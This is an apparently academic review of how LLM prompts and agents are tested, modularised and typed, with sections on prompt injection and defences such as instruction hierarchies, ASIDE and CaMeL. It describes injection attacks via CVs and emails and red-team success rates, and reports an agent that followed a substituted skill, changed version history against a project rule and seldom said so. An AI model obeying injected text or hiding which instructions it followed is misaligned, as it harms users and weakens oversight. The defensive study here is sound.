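In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) try to predict which groups of similar cases need testing after a change. They used mini-swe-agent, an agent that repairs software faults, and a set of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. Running an agent on hundreds of such tasks can be slow and expensive.

CASPER uses logs from the old version to divide the tasks into 52 to 60 groups of 5 to 19 tasks each. Within a group, the agent worked in similar ways and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change, the developer runs one to four tasks from each group. CASPER then uses the results and the new logs to estimate which groups the agent now does worse on, and puts those first for further testing.

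This order found regressed groups sooner than a random order did, with a score 7.7% to 49.5% higher depending on the change and the number of tasks sampled. The improvement ranged from 8% to 34% with one task per group, and from 37% to 46% with four. But four tasks from each of 52 groups make 208 runs, over 40% of the whole set. The method is most attractive when a developer can run only one or two tasks per group, but its predictions are generally weaker in that case.

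Testing continues after release because users will send requests that no evaluation set contains. A developer can record the full input and output of each call, send the new version to a small share of users first, and keep the old version ready. Randomly assigning users to the two versions over the same period makes the comparison fair, since requests in July may be harder than those in June. *Measuring Agents in Production* includes case studies in which some teams had a judge rate its confidence in each response and sent the low-confidence responses to experts. People also checked a random sample of the other responses, which can catch mistakes that the judge rated with high confidence.

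### How much testing developers do

Public code repositories suggest that few developers follow all these steps. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories, up to August 2024. Developers added material to prompts more than three times as often as they removed it. Only 21.9% of the commit messages for these changes mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts".

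The researchers confirmed 15 cases in which an edit made a prompt contradict itself. In one, a developer changed an instruction to write code in chunks of 150 lines but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end. Fifteen is probably an undercount, since people reviewed only the 205 changes that a 2024 model had selected. The researchers also tried to check whether prompt edits had the effects that developers intended, but only seven of the 101 projects with documented changes had tests or example inputs that made this possible.

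Agent developers mostly test parts of their software other than prompts. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to predictable components such as tools and workflows, and prompts appeared in around 1% of tests. The study covers unit tests, which check small pieces of code, so it would miss evaluation sets that companies keep elsewhere. More developers probably test their prompts than the 1% figure suggests.

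Newer studies don't show much improvement. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agents that were popular in May 2026. The agents' tests mainly checked basic functions and rarely covered hostile inputs or failures that develop over several tool calls. One reason may be that ordinary testing tools check for a single right answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls for tools that can test a statement about many runs, such as "at least 95% of these succeed".

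*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well tests covered the ordinary code around the model in ten large agents. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output. When the researchers inserted small faults into that code, the tests caught an average of only 33.6% of them, ranging from 3.6% for the research agent RD-Agent to 70.9% for the programming agent Kimi Code.

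Code that handles model output was poorly tested in these projects, as Xiong and colleagues stress, but their figures show that the rest of the code was hardly better tested. Tests ran 49% of all lines, and they covered a smaller share of the decision points in the whole code than in the part that depends on the model. Poor testing of the code that handles model output still matters, because that code turns the model's words into actions. When the researchers generated better tests automatically, they found 122 faults, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69.

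### When nobody edits the prompt

A prompt can stop working without any change to its text. Users may begin to ask different questions, the surrounding software may supply different information, or the provider may update the model. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the last case with an imaginary home assistant. When someone says that it is too dark to read, the assistant turns on the lights. After a model update, it sometimes asks "Would you like me to turn on the reading lamp?" instead, which is also a reasonable response but changes how the product behaves.

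In the best-known measurement of such a change, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou used the same prompt to ask the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June version also began to put formatting marks around the code it wrote, so programs that had run the code directly stopped working. Dingler uses the study as his main example of drift.

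Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour and not a loss of ability. Its original version had tested only prime numbers. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" would score much lower on that test, even if it had never been able to tell primes from composites. The 84% and 51% come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, on which giving the same answer every time would score 50%. The researchers attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when prompted to.

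The objection is right about ability, but a developer whose prompt worked in March still got far more wrong answers in June. The distinction between ability and behaviour matters mainly when fixing the prompt, because new wording can often bring back behaviour that an update has changed but can't restore an ability the model has lost.

Providers now usually let developers stay on a fixed version of a model for some time, which postpones the problem until the provider retires that version. Muse and colleagues tested mini-swe-agent before and after two changes of model, between releases from late 2025, and two changes to the prompt. They counted a group of tasks as worse if the agent failed even one more task in it than before.

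| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Commands sent as tool calls instead of formatted text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Both model changes raised the overall rate, but each time the agent did worse on some groups of tasks, which the average alone would hide. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because rerunning the same agent on the same tasks would also change a few results. The counts are therefore better read as upper limits on the damage from changing models.

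The new submission instructions did more harm than either change of model. The agent's developers had renamed the command for submitting finished work, told the agent to use it only after completing everything, and added that it could do nothing further afterwards. With these changes, the agent solved 29 fewer tasks out of 500, whereas renaming a command throughout an ordinary program doesn't change what the program does. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so a loss of this size would be hard to attribute to chance unless more than about 219 tasks were solved by only one version. The experiment changed several sentences at once and used one small model, so it doesn't show which sentence caused the loss or whether a stronger model would have avoided it.

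### Two edits that went wrong

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on X. Grok then began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations (The Decoder, 2025). In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

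xAI already had a review process, but whoever made the edit had got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch for problems at all hours. It had blamed another unauthorised change for a similar controversy in February.

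Dingler describes the remedy as version control, which records every change and lets people restore an earlier version. Version control makes a bad edit easier to find and reverse, but it would not have prevented this one. For that, xAI needed its servers to reject any prompt that had not passed review. Testing the prompt on even a small set of everyday questions would probably have exposed the fault, since Grok's answers mentioned the subject when nobody had asked about it, but the test would only have helped if nobody could bypass it.

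Anthropic's case from April 2026 is more useful for understanding testing, because the company did test the change. The models behind Claude Code, its programming agent, tended to write too much. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, "unless the task requires more detail", as quoted by The Decoder. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, according to InfoQ (2026). Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

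A drop of that size is hard to detect. If the model had solved 80% of tasks before the edit and 77% afterwards, a test with separate cases for each version would have needed about 2,900 cases per version. Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might not have been enough. It is also not obvious that limiting message length would affect code quality. One possible reason is that the model reads its own earlier messages as it works, and shorter ones give it less information to work from.

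Two other changes to Claude Code made the fault harder to recognise. One altered the default amount of reasoning. The other introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from its context, so the agent could get worse even when its instructions had not changed. The three changes reached different users at different times. Users had been complaining since early March, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. The company now requires every change to the system prompt to pass broad tests for each model, and more of its staff will use the same version of the product as the public.

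### Prompts as engineered artefacts

Dingler argues that such failures come from treating prompts as messages instead of software. He uses "prompt engineering" only for the skill of wording a request and judging the reply. He thinks companies need "programmatic prompting", which treats the prompt as an artefact with an owner, a contract and a recorded history. The artefact includes the wording, examples, settings and choice of model. Developers would give each model call a defined interface, test the prompt automatically whenever any of these parts changed, and monitor it in use.

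He considers the two activities different in kind. An evaluation set of five examples estimates the same rate as a set of 5,000, only less precisely, but without a recorded specification there is no rate to estimate and "regression" has no meaning. This is true of automatic tests but too strong as a general claim. Users of Claude Code noticed, without consulting a specification, that it had got worse. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study worked out much of their standard by looking at outputs, which suggests that a contract should come partly out of early trial and error.

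Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Dingler extends the term to "prompt debt", which covers prompts that nobody owns or tests, phrases whose purpose everyone has forgotten, and wording that works only with one version of a model. Developers admit to some of this debt in code comments. Dingler cites a 2025 study by Aljohani and Do, which searched more than 93,000 files for such comments and found that prompts were the largest category of debt specific to LLMs. He believes that most prompt debt is silent, because developers who have never tested a prompt can't know it is faulty. That is plausible, and the edits in *Prompting in the Wild* that contradicted the rest of the prompt are the kind of fault he has in mind. But nobody has measured how much silent debt there is, and Dingler lists this as an open problem.

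He explains the debt in economic terms. Tests of ordinary code cost almost nothing to run, while an evaluation set costs money every time it is run, and the harm it prevents is invisible. That cost varies widely, however. Running 430 requests through two versions of a short prompt, at 2,000 tokens each, uses about 1.7 million tokens, which costs less than two dollars at one dollar per million. For a software agent that works for an hour on every task, the cost could well discourage testing. For a short prompt, labor is the greater expense, since grading the 860 replies by hand at two minutes each would take almost 29 hours. The cost of running tests also cannot explain why so few of the projects that Tafreshipour and colleagues examined even had usable example inputs, which cost nothing to store.

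Dingler argues that better models won't make all this unnecessary, because they also encourage people to build more ambitious systems, whose parts still have to work together through every update. The evidence from 2026 supports him so far. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the best models available when one sentence about brevity made it worse at programming.

He has less evidence that the full discipline is worth the effort. His examples show what went wrong at particular companies, but he doesn't compare teams that follow these practices with teams that don't. Anthropic already did much of what he recommends for the Claude Code prompt, including testing it before release and having a way to undo the change. The bad line still reached users, though Anthropic removed it after four days.

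## Can prompts be built from separate parts and kept apart from data?

Anthropic found that its sentence limiting the length of Claude Code's messages did harm when combined with other changes to the prompt. Programmers rarely want to check such combinations, so they divide software into modules, which are parts of a program, such as functions or files, that other parts can use without depending on how they work inside.

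### What modules do for ordinary code

These two functions work out part of a traveller's costs:

```python
def hotel_cost(nights, rate):
    total = nights * rate
    return total

def meal_cost(days, budget):
    total = days * budget
    return total
```

Both functions use the name `total`, but each `total` has its own scope, the region of the program where the name has that meaning. The interface of `hotel_cost` is the two numbers it takes and the number it returns. A programmer can rewrite the calculation inside `hotel_cost` without changing what `meal_cost` returns.

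*What You See Is What It Does* (2025) traces this way of dividing programs to David Parnas, who recommended building each module around one design decision and called this "information hiding". Ordinary modules can still interfere with each other, for example by changing the same global variable. But the programming language determines which connections are possible, so a programmer can search for them.

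Suppose the travel adviser's prompt has a section headed "Hotels", which ends with "keep it short", followed by one headed "Meals". The developer wants short answers only about hotels, but each position in a transformer can use information from every earlier position, so the instruction may also shorten the advice about meals. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, describe a heading as "a statistical hint, not a scope boundary". A heading separates instructions only to the extent that training has led the model to treat the text under it as belonging together. A current model may well get this example right, but the developer has to test it to find out.

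### How developers assemble a prompt

A coding agent's context window usually begins with a system prompt from the company that makes the agent. The agent's software then adds instructions from the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. Developers often put these instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, which may describe the project's structure, coding conventions and commands for running tests. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such a file, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026).

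A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as writing commit messages (the notes that describe changes to code). Each skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about two million skills in public collections, including some duplicates. The median instruction file was about 1,200 tokens long.

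*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude Code loads skills. It first puts only each skill's name and description in the context window, with descriptions limited to 1,536 characters. It adds a skill's full instructions only when the model chooses that skill for the user's request. The model therefore has to choose between similar skills before reading their full instructions.

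If a personal skill and a project skill have the same name, Claude Code uses the personal one, Gemini CLI uses the project's, and Codex lists both. A developer working in one repository can therefore get different instructions in different agents.

### Do instruction files help?

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten repositories, with and without the repository's AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time was 28.6% lower and median output tokens were 16.6% lower. They checked 50 results for obviously incomplete work but did not test whether the code was correct.

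Gloaguen and colleagues did test correctness, with four combinations of agent and model. On 138 tasks from repositories with developer-written files, those files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Agent-generated files lowered it slightly and raised costs by 20–23%. The agents did follow the files. For example, they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant code sooner.

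These studies' findings on cost conflict, since Gloaguen and colleagues found that the developers' files also made agents take more steps. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) suggests that earlier results conflicted because one study used Codex and the other used Claude. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested both, and Codex's average cost rose too.

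Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, three times per condition. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts without an AGENTS.md file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. By Khatri's calculation, it would have missed a true improvement of 30 percentage points 43% of the time.

Khatri found that when an agent narrowly failed, it had usually made a design or coding mistake that no extra fact about the repository would have prevented. One file did contain a fact that was slow to discover, which was that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. It also finished about 24% sooner, though this comparison covers only five tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise recommend limiting these files to requirements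 that the agent would not otherwise find.

### Do skills help?

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills that people had selected for each task raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering, perhaps because models already know more of the procedures that programmers use. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which covers only software engineering, skills raised the pass rate from 76.59% to 76.93%.

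The larger figure probably overstates the benefit in everyday use. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which would raise the average gain. They also supplied suitable skills for every task, whereas *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that an agent in practice has to choose from whatever skills its user has installed.

Even suitable skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by prescribing an elaborate procedure when a simpler one would have worked. Agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents without skills. Scores rose by 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, and by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Conflicting guidance may explain the smaller gain, but the tasks that came with many skills may also have been harder to help with.

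### Two skills for the same job

Yan and colleagues reconstructed the skills installed in 20,947 repositories and estimated that nearly one in four skills shared a project with another skill for the same job. They then ran 312 such pairs in Claude Code with three models. Adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. In a smaller check on Codex, the reduction was 18.2 points.

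The agents completed just as many tasks, so an ordinary test would have missed the change. One project's skill for saving notes on unfinished work prohibited changing the project's version history. When the researchers added a similar skill, the agent used that one instead and recorded the work in the history, without mentioning which skill it had followed. Across all runs in which the similar skill replaced the original, the agent named the skill it had used in only 0.9% of its final replies.

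Compliance with requirements found only in the original skill fell by a modest 5.6 points on average. The researchers largely prevented this with a small piece of ordinary code that blocked the agent's first attempt to read the similar skill. The agent then switched to the original in 96% of cases.

In that study, the agent often read only one of the two skills. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, put both skills in the context window to see whether models would combine them. They wrote 16 pairs of skills, using only rules that code could check. Of each skill's six rules, one contradicted a rule in the other skill, one was the same in both, one was compatible with the other skill only if the model arranged its output carefully, and three were unrelated to the other skill.

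Seven models followed 93–99% of a skill's rules when given that skill alone, and nearly as many when also given a skill for a different job. When the second skill was for the same job, they followed only 61–62%. The contradiction between the two skills explains little of this drop, because an output could still satisfy 11 of their 12 rules, or 92%. An output that follows one skill completely, and the other only where they agree, satisfies seven of the 12, or 58%. Most models usually came close to this pattern, following all three unconnected rules of one skill and none of the other's, although they could have followed all six.

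The main cause of this all-or-nothing pattern was the worked example at the end of each skill, which obeyed only that skill's rules. The models copied the example's format. When both files ended with an example that obeyed both skills, the pattern appeared in only 1–15% of outputs. Stating which skill had priority did not help. The best remedy was a single file that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the two originals. With that file, all seven models followed 96–99% of the rules that could be satisfied together.

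The strongest models tested on following the skills were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, both from 2025, so current models may combine skills better. The remedy also removes modularity, because two files that each worked separately had to become one, and a change to either original would require another merge.

### An irrelevant edit that moved a score

Lin and Liu looked for interference in a working agent that compares a candidate's CV with job descriptions. Its instructions are spread over several text files, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each match from 1 to 5. One shared file contains a table that sorts jobs into types by keyword. The researchers added an entry for professional chefs, with a note about cooking, although none of the 12 test job descriptions was for a chef.

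They scored each job three times with the original prompt and three times with each of three edited versions, for 144 trials in all. The chef entry raised the average score by 0.17 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31) but did not change any of the agent's recommendations. With only 12 jobs, though, an edit that changes as many as a fifth of recommendations could have changed none by chance.

The evidence for the shift itself is also weak. Scores rose for eight of the 12 jobs, and a fair coin gives at least eight heads in 12 tosses about 19% of the time. Lin and Liu calculated their interval by resampling the 12 differences, which tends to make intervals too narrow for such small samples. The average difference was 0.63 standard deviations, so an ordinary paired t-test gives t = 0.63 × √12 = 2.18, just below the 2.20 needed for significance at the 5% level. Lin and Liu also announced a second test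 as confirmation but did not report its result.

They chose this score because it was "most directly downstream" of the table they edited, so the experiment changed something the score was supposed to depend on. In ordinary code, adding an entry for chefs would not change the scores of other jobs. A real shift in those scores would therefore mean that the change had not stayed local, but it would not show that unrelated modules interfere with each other.

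Another edit tested that more directly by adding 200 lines of instructions for evaluating recipes. The average score changed by −0.03 (interval −0.19 to 0.11). Changing the layout of other files changed the score by −0.08 (interval −0.25 to 0.08). Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are too wide to rule out an effect as large as 0.17. These results fit Razmara and colleagues' finding that unrelated skills did little harm, and suggest that developers should worry most about parts of a prompt that concern the same decision.

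Testing every combination is impractical for large collections of skills, since 10,000 skills form about 50 million pairs. A developer can instead isolate two prompts by running them in separate context windows and having ordinary code pass the results between them. If the hotel prompt returns only a price, its wording can't affect the advice about meals. But if the traveller mentions a nut allergy while discussing hotels, the meal prompt won't receive it unless the developer's code passes it on.

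### When a model takes data for instructions

Skills and AGENTS.md files are meant to be instructions, but an agent's context window may also contain emails, web pages and other documents from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in such a document so that a model will treat it as a command.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs query them in a language called SQL, and programmers often built a query by pasting a customer's input into the SQL text. A malicious customer could then enter something that the database would execute. Parameterised queries prevent this:

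```sql
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = ?
```

The program supplies the surname separately from the query. The database has already fixed the query's structure, so it can only compare whatever the customer types with stored values, not execute it.

A prompt template with a blank for a document looks similar, but the model receives the instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned security specialists against treating the two problems as alike in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In his example, a job candidate's CV contains a hidden message to the model in a recruiter's system. He thinks developers may never be able to prevent such attacks as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

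The right boundary between instructions and data also depends on what the user wants. If someone asks an agent to install a program by following a web page, the agent has to treat the page as instructions. If they ask for a summary of the same page, the agent should treat it only as data. The agent therefore has to decide where the boundary lies for every request, whereas a database programmer decides once, when writing the query.

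### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to give instructions different priority depending on their source. System instructions come first, followed by those from the developer, the user and tools, where tool messages contain things like search results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting from the top. Then

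Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the developer forbids bookings and the user asks for a short plan, the model should write one without booking anything. If the user asks for a booking, the two instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the user's.

Taken literally, this rule does not keep instructions apart from data. It requires the model to follow an instruction on a web page if no higher-level instruction conflicts with it, even though the user never asked for that. Guo and colleagues describe tool messages as untrusted, but a model also needs to learn that most text in a document is not addressed to it.

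To train GPT-5-Mini, researchers had another model write lower-priority messages that conflicted with higher-priority instructions, test them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revise them. Python code then checked whether GPT-5-Mini's response obeyed the higher-priority instruction. The tasks were otherwise easy, so that most failures would come from the conflict. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

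Training raised the average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them adjust their attempts as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the responses. Their tasks differed from those in the fixed set, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a perfect score on known attacks is poor evidence of safety against someone who keeps trying. Training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat. Its answers beat those of an older model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

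Newer models still don't resist every attack. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections. Models from other developers may be further behind. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

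### Marking data inside the network

Developers can put tags around a document to mark it as data. This makes injection harder, but the tags are text, so a document can contain them too. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes marking data in the token vectors, where a document's text cannot forge the mark. An ordinary transformer gives a token the same starting vector wherever it appears. ASIDE uses that vector when the token is in an instruction and a rotated version when it is in data. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn changes (1, 0) to (0, 1). Rotating all the data vectors in the same way preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so the relationships between words in a document stay the same. Another method adds a learned vector to each token to indicate its priority level.

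The surrounding software decides which tokens get the mark, so an attacker can't remove it by choosing different words. But the network still has to learn what the mark means, and its output still has to depend on the data, as a summary depends on its document. Marking therefore makes the distinction between instructions and data easier to learn, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

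*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that shared layers can't preserve the distinction between instructions and data all the way to the output. It reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of the difference between the vectors for instructions and for user text rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then declined towards the output. This supports the argument only weakly, because instructions and user messages also differ in subject and style, and the last layers mainly have to predict the next token, whatever the source of the text. Llama also uses no such mark, so the measurement can't show how well marking would work.

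### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Ordinary code can limit the damage even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. David C passes on a simple version of this principle, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that summarises emails from strangers should therefore be unable to delete files or make payments.

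A system called CaMeL keeps the user's request apart from data by dividing the work between two models and an interpreter. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an itinerary to Anna at the address in her last email. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the steps: find the email, extract the address and send the itinerary. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the email and returns the address. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against security rules.

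Text in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. It might make the second model return the wrong address, but the interpreter can refuse to send the itinerary there. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing tasks about as well as before.

This protection depends on the rules people write for the interpreter. If they allow any address found in an email that appears to come from Anna, the interpreter will also accept an address from a forged email. The design also doesn't check whether the data is true, so a false hotel price on a web page can still end up in the itinerary. It suits requests whose steps are clear in advance, and is much harder to apply when a user says "do whatever Anna asks in her email", because the user wants the email to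 direct the agent. The developer then has to decide which actions an email may cause.

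## Can prompts be given types, compiled or improved by machine?

A video-meeting product that lists a participant's tasks and deadlines might also put them in a calendar. A person can understand "by Friday", but calendar software needs a date such as 2026-03-13. In a typed programming language, the developer declares what kind of value a function returns, and the compiler rejects code that returns anything else. A developer can write a similar contract for a model's output as a schema, which names the fields and the values each may hold:

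```
task: text
deadline: a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD, or null if there is none
```

Suppose the notes of a meeting on Monday, 9 March 2026 read "Anna will send the budget by Friday. Ben will look for a new supplier." The correct output has two entries. Anna's deadline is 2026-03-13 and Ben's is null.

### Ruling out tokens

Describing the schema in the prompt usually works, but a model may still write "Friday". Constrained decoding makes this impossible. Software tracks how much of the schema the output has filled so far and works out which tokens could come next in a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule for a token s as

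P′(s) = P(s) / Z if the schema permits s, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of all the permitted tokens.

When the model reaches Anna's deadline, the schema permits either a quotation mark, which begins a date, or null. Suppose the model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.70, null 0.10 and the bare word "Friday" 0.20. The two permitted options add up to Z = 0.80, so the probability of the quotation mark rises to 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. After the quotation mark, suppose the model gives "2026" a probability of 0.60 and "Friday" 0.40. Only "2026" can begin a date, so its probability rises to 1. If the rest of the correct date also has a probability of 1, the schema raises the chance of a correct deadline from 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 to 0.875.

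In general, the constraint divides the probability of the correct output by the product of the Zs at each step, here 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. No Z can exceed 1, so the constraint cannot lower that probability. Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning stay the same, and that the correct output fits the schema.

The last condition is easy to break. If the developer forgets to permit null, the model has to give Ben a deadline, even if it would otherwise have written null with a probability of 0.99. The result will be a correctly formatted date that nobody mentioned at the meeting.

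### Do constraints make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict output formats could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they sometimes helped with classification. This is consistent with the proof, because asking for JSON changes the prompt, and a schema with room only for the answer prevents the model from writing a chain of thought first.

*The Format Tax* (2026) separated these causes and found that most of the loss came from asking for a format, not from blocking tokens. All six open models it tested were less accurate on average when they had to produce a format, while recent closed models mostly were not. Letting a model solve the problem before formatting the answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. A causal analysis cited in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

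Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained output with the same prompt and format, using open models with up to 32 billion weights. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of several names. It reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer from its reasoning. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy for all six Qwen models in the comparison, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Some of this gain comes from the scoring, which counted a correct answer as wrong if the software could not extract it. That rule is fair when the output goes to a program such as a calendar, which couldn't use such an answer either.

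Results were less predictable when the model had to reason inside the JSON. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 71.6% this way, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts and runs. It averaged 86.9% when it reasoned freely and only the extraction was constrained. But Qwen3-8B did better inside the JSON, with 78.4% compared with 72.4%. A developer whose prompt involves working out dates should probably let the model reason freely before the constrained output begins, and test both arrangements.

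### Repairing the output afterwards

Another approach lets the model write freely and repairs the result. BAML, a language for declaring prompts as typed functions, does this with what Dingler calls schema-aligned parsing. Its parser compares the output with the schema and tolerates small faults, such as a missing bracket or an introductory sentence before the JSON. Repair works with any provider because it needs no control over how the model picks tokens.

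A parser can restore a missing bracket without knowing anything about the meeting, but it cannot restore a date that way. If the model writes "Friday", the parser must either reject the entry or guess which Friday. Dingler sees a trade-off in constraining the model's output, which guarantees the syntax but can harm reasoning. The 2026 evidence weakens that objection, at least when the model can reason first.

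Both methods guarantee only the form. An entry that gives Anna's task to Ben fits the schema equally well.

### From LMQL to DSPy

Luca Beurer-Kellner, Marc Fischer and Martin Vechev introduced LMQL, an early language for prompts, in 2022. An LMQL program mixes prompt text with blanks for the model to fill, and attaches conditions to the blanks. A simplified version of the meeting prompt might look like this:

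```
"Notes: {notes}\n"
"Task: [TASK]\n"
"Day: [DAY]"
where STOPS_AT(TASK, "\n") and DAY in ["Monday", "Friday", "none"]
```

The program supplies `notes`, and the model fills in `TASK` and `DAY`. LMQL enforces the conditions by restricting which tokens the model can generate. Ordinary code can then use `DAY` like any other variable. The developer still has to write the exact words that surround the blanks.

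DSPy, a Python framework that appeared in 2023, makes that wording replaceable. The developer writes a signature, which declares a step's inputs and outputs, and DSPy builds the prompt from it:

```python
class Task(BaseModel):
    description: str
    deadline: Optional[date]

class ExtractTasks(dspy.Signature):
    """List the tasks that this participant agreed to do."""
    notes: str = dspy.InputField()
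    meeting_date: date = dspy.InputField()
    participant: str = dspy.InputField()
    tasks: list[Task] = dspy.OutputField()

extract = dspy.Predict(ExtractTasks)
```

The meeting date is an input because "Friday" is ambiguous without it. `Optional[date]` means the deadline is either a date or nothing, so if the developer passes it to a calendar function that requires a date, a type checker can report the mismatch before the model runs.

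Dingler compares this division to the one between an interface and its implementation, since DSPy can rewrite the prompt without changing the code that calls `extract`. The division is incomplete, though, because DSPy puts the description and the field names into the prompt. Renaming `participant` to `p` could therefore change the answers, which it would not do in ordinary code.

### Letting a prompt change a program's variables

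With a typed signature, data crosses between the program and the model only through declared inputs and outputs. Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, remove most of that barrier. Their system, Nightjar, lets a prompt inside a Python program read and change the program's variables directly:

```python
@nightjar.fn
def main(tasks):
    while True:
        notes = input("Notes: ")
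        """prompt
        Add each task in <notes> to <tasks>, under the person's name.
        Save a one-line <:summary> of the changes.
        If <notes> asks to stop, break out of the loop.
        """
        print(summary)
```

The marks `<notes>` and `<tasks>` refer to existing variables, and `<:summary>` refers to one that the prompt must set. When Python reaches the prompt, an LLM agent takes over and sends requests to Nightjar, for example to look up `notes` or add an entry to `tasks`. Nightjar performs each request and returns control to the agent. If the agent requests a break, Nightjar instead exits the loop, and the program continues after it.

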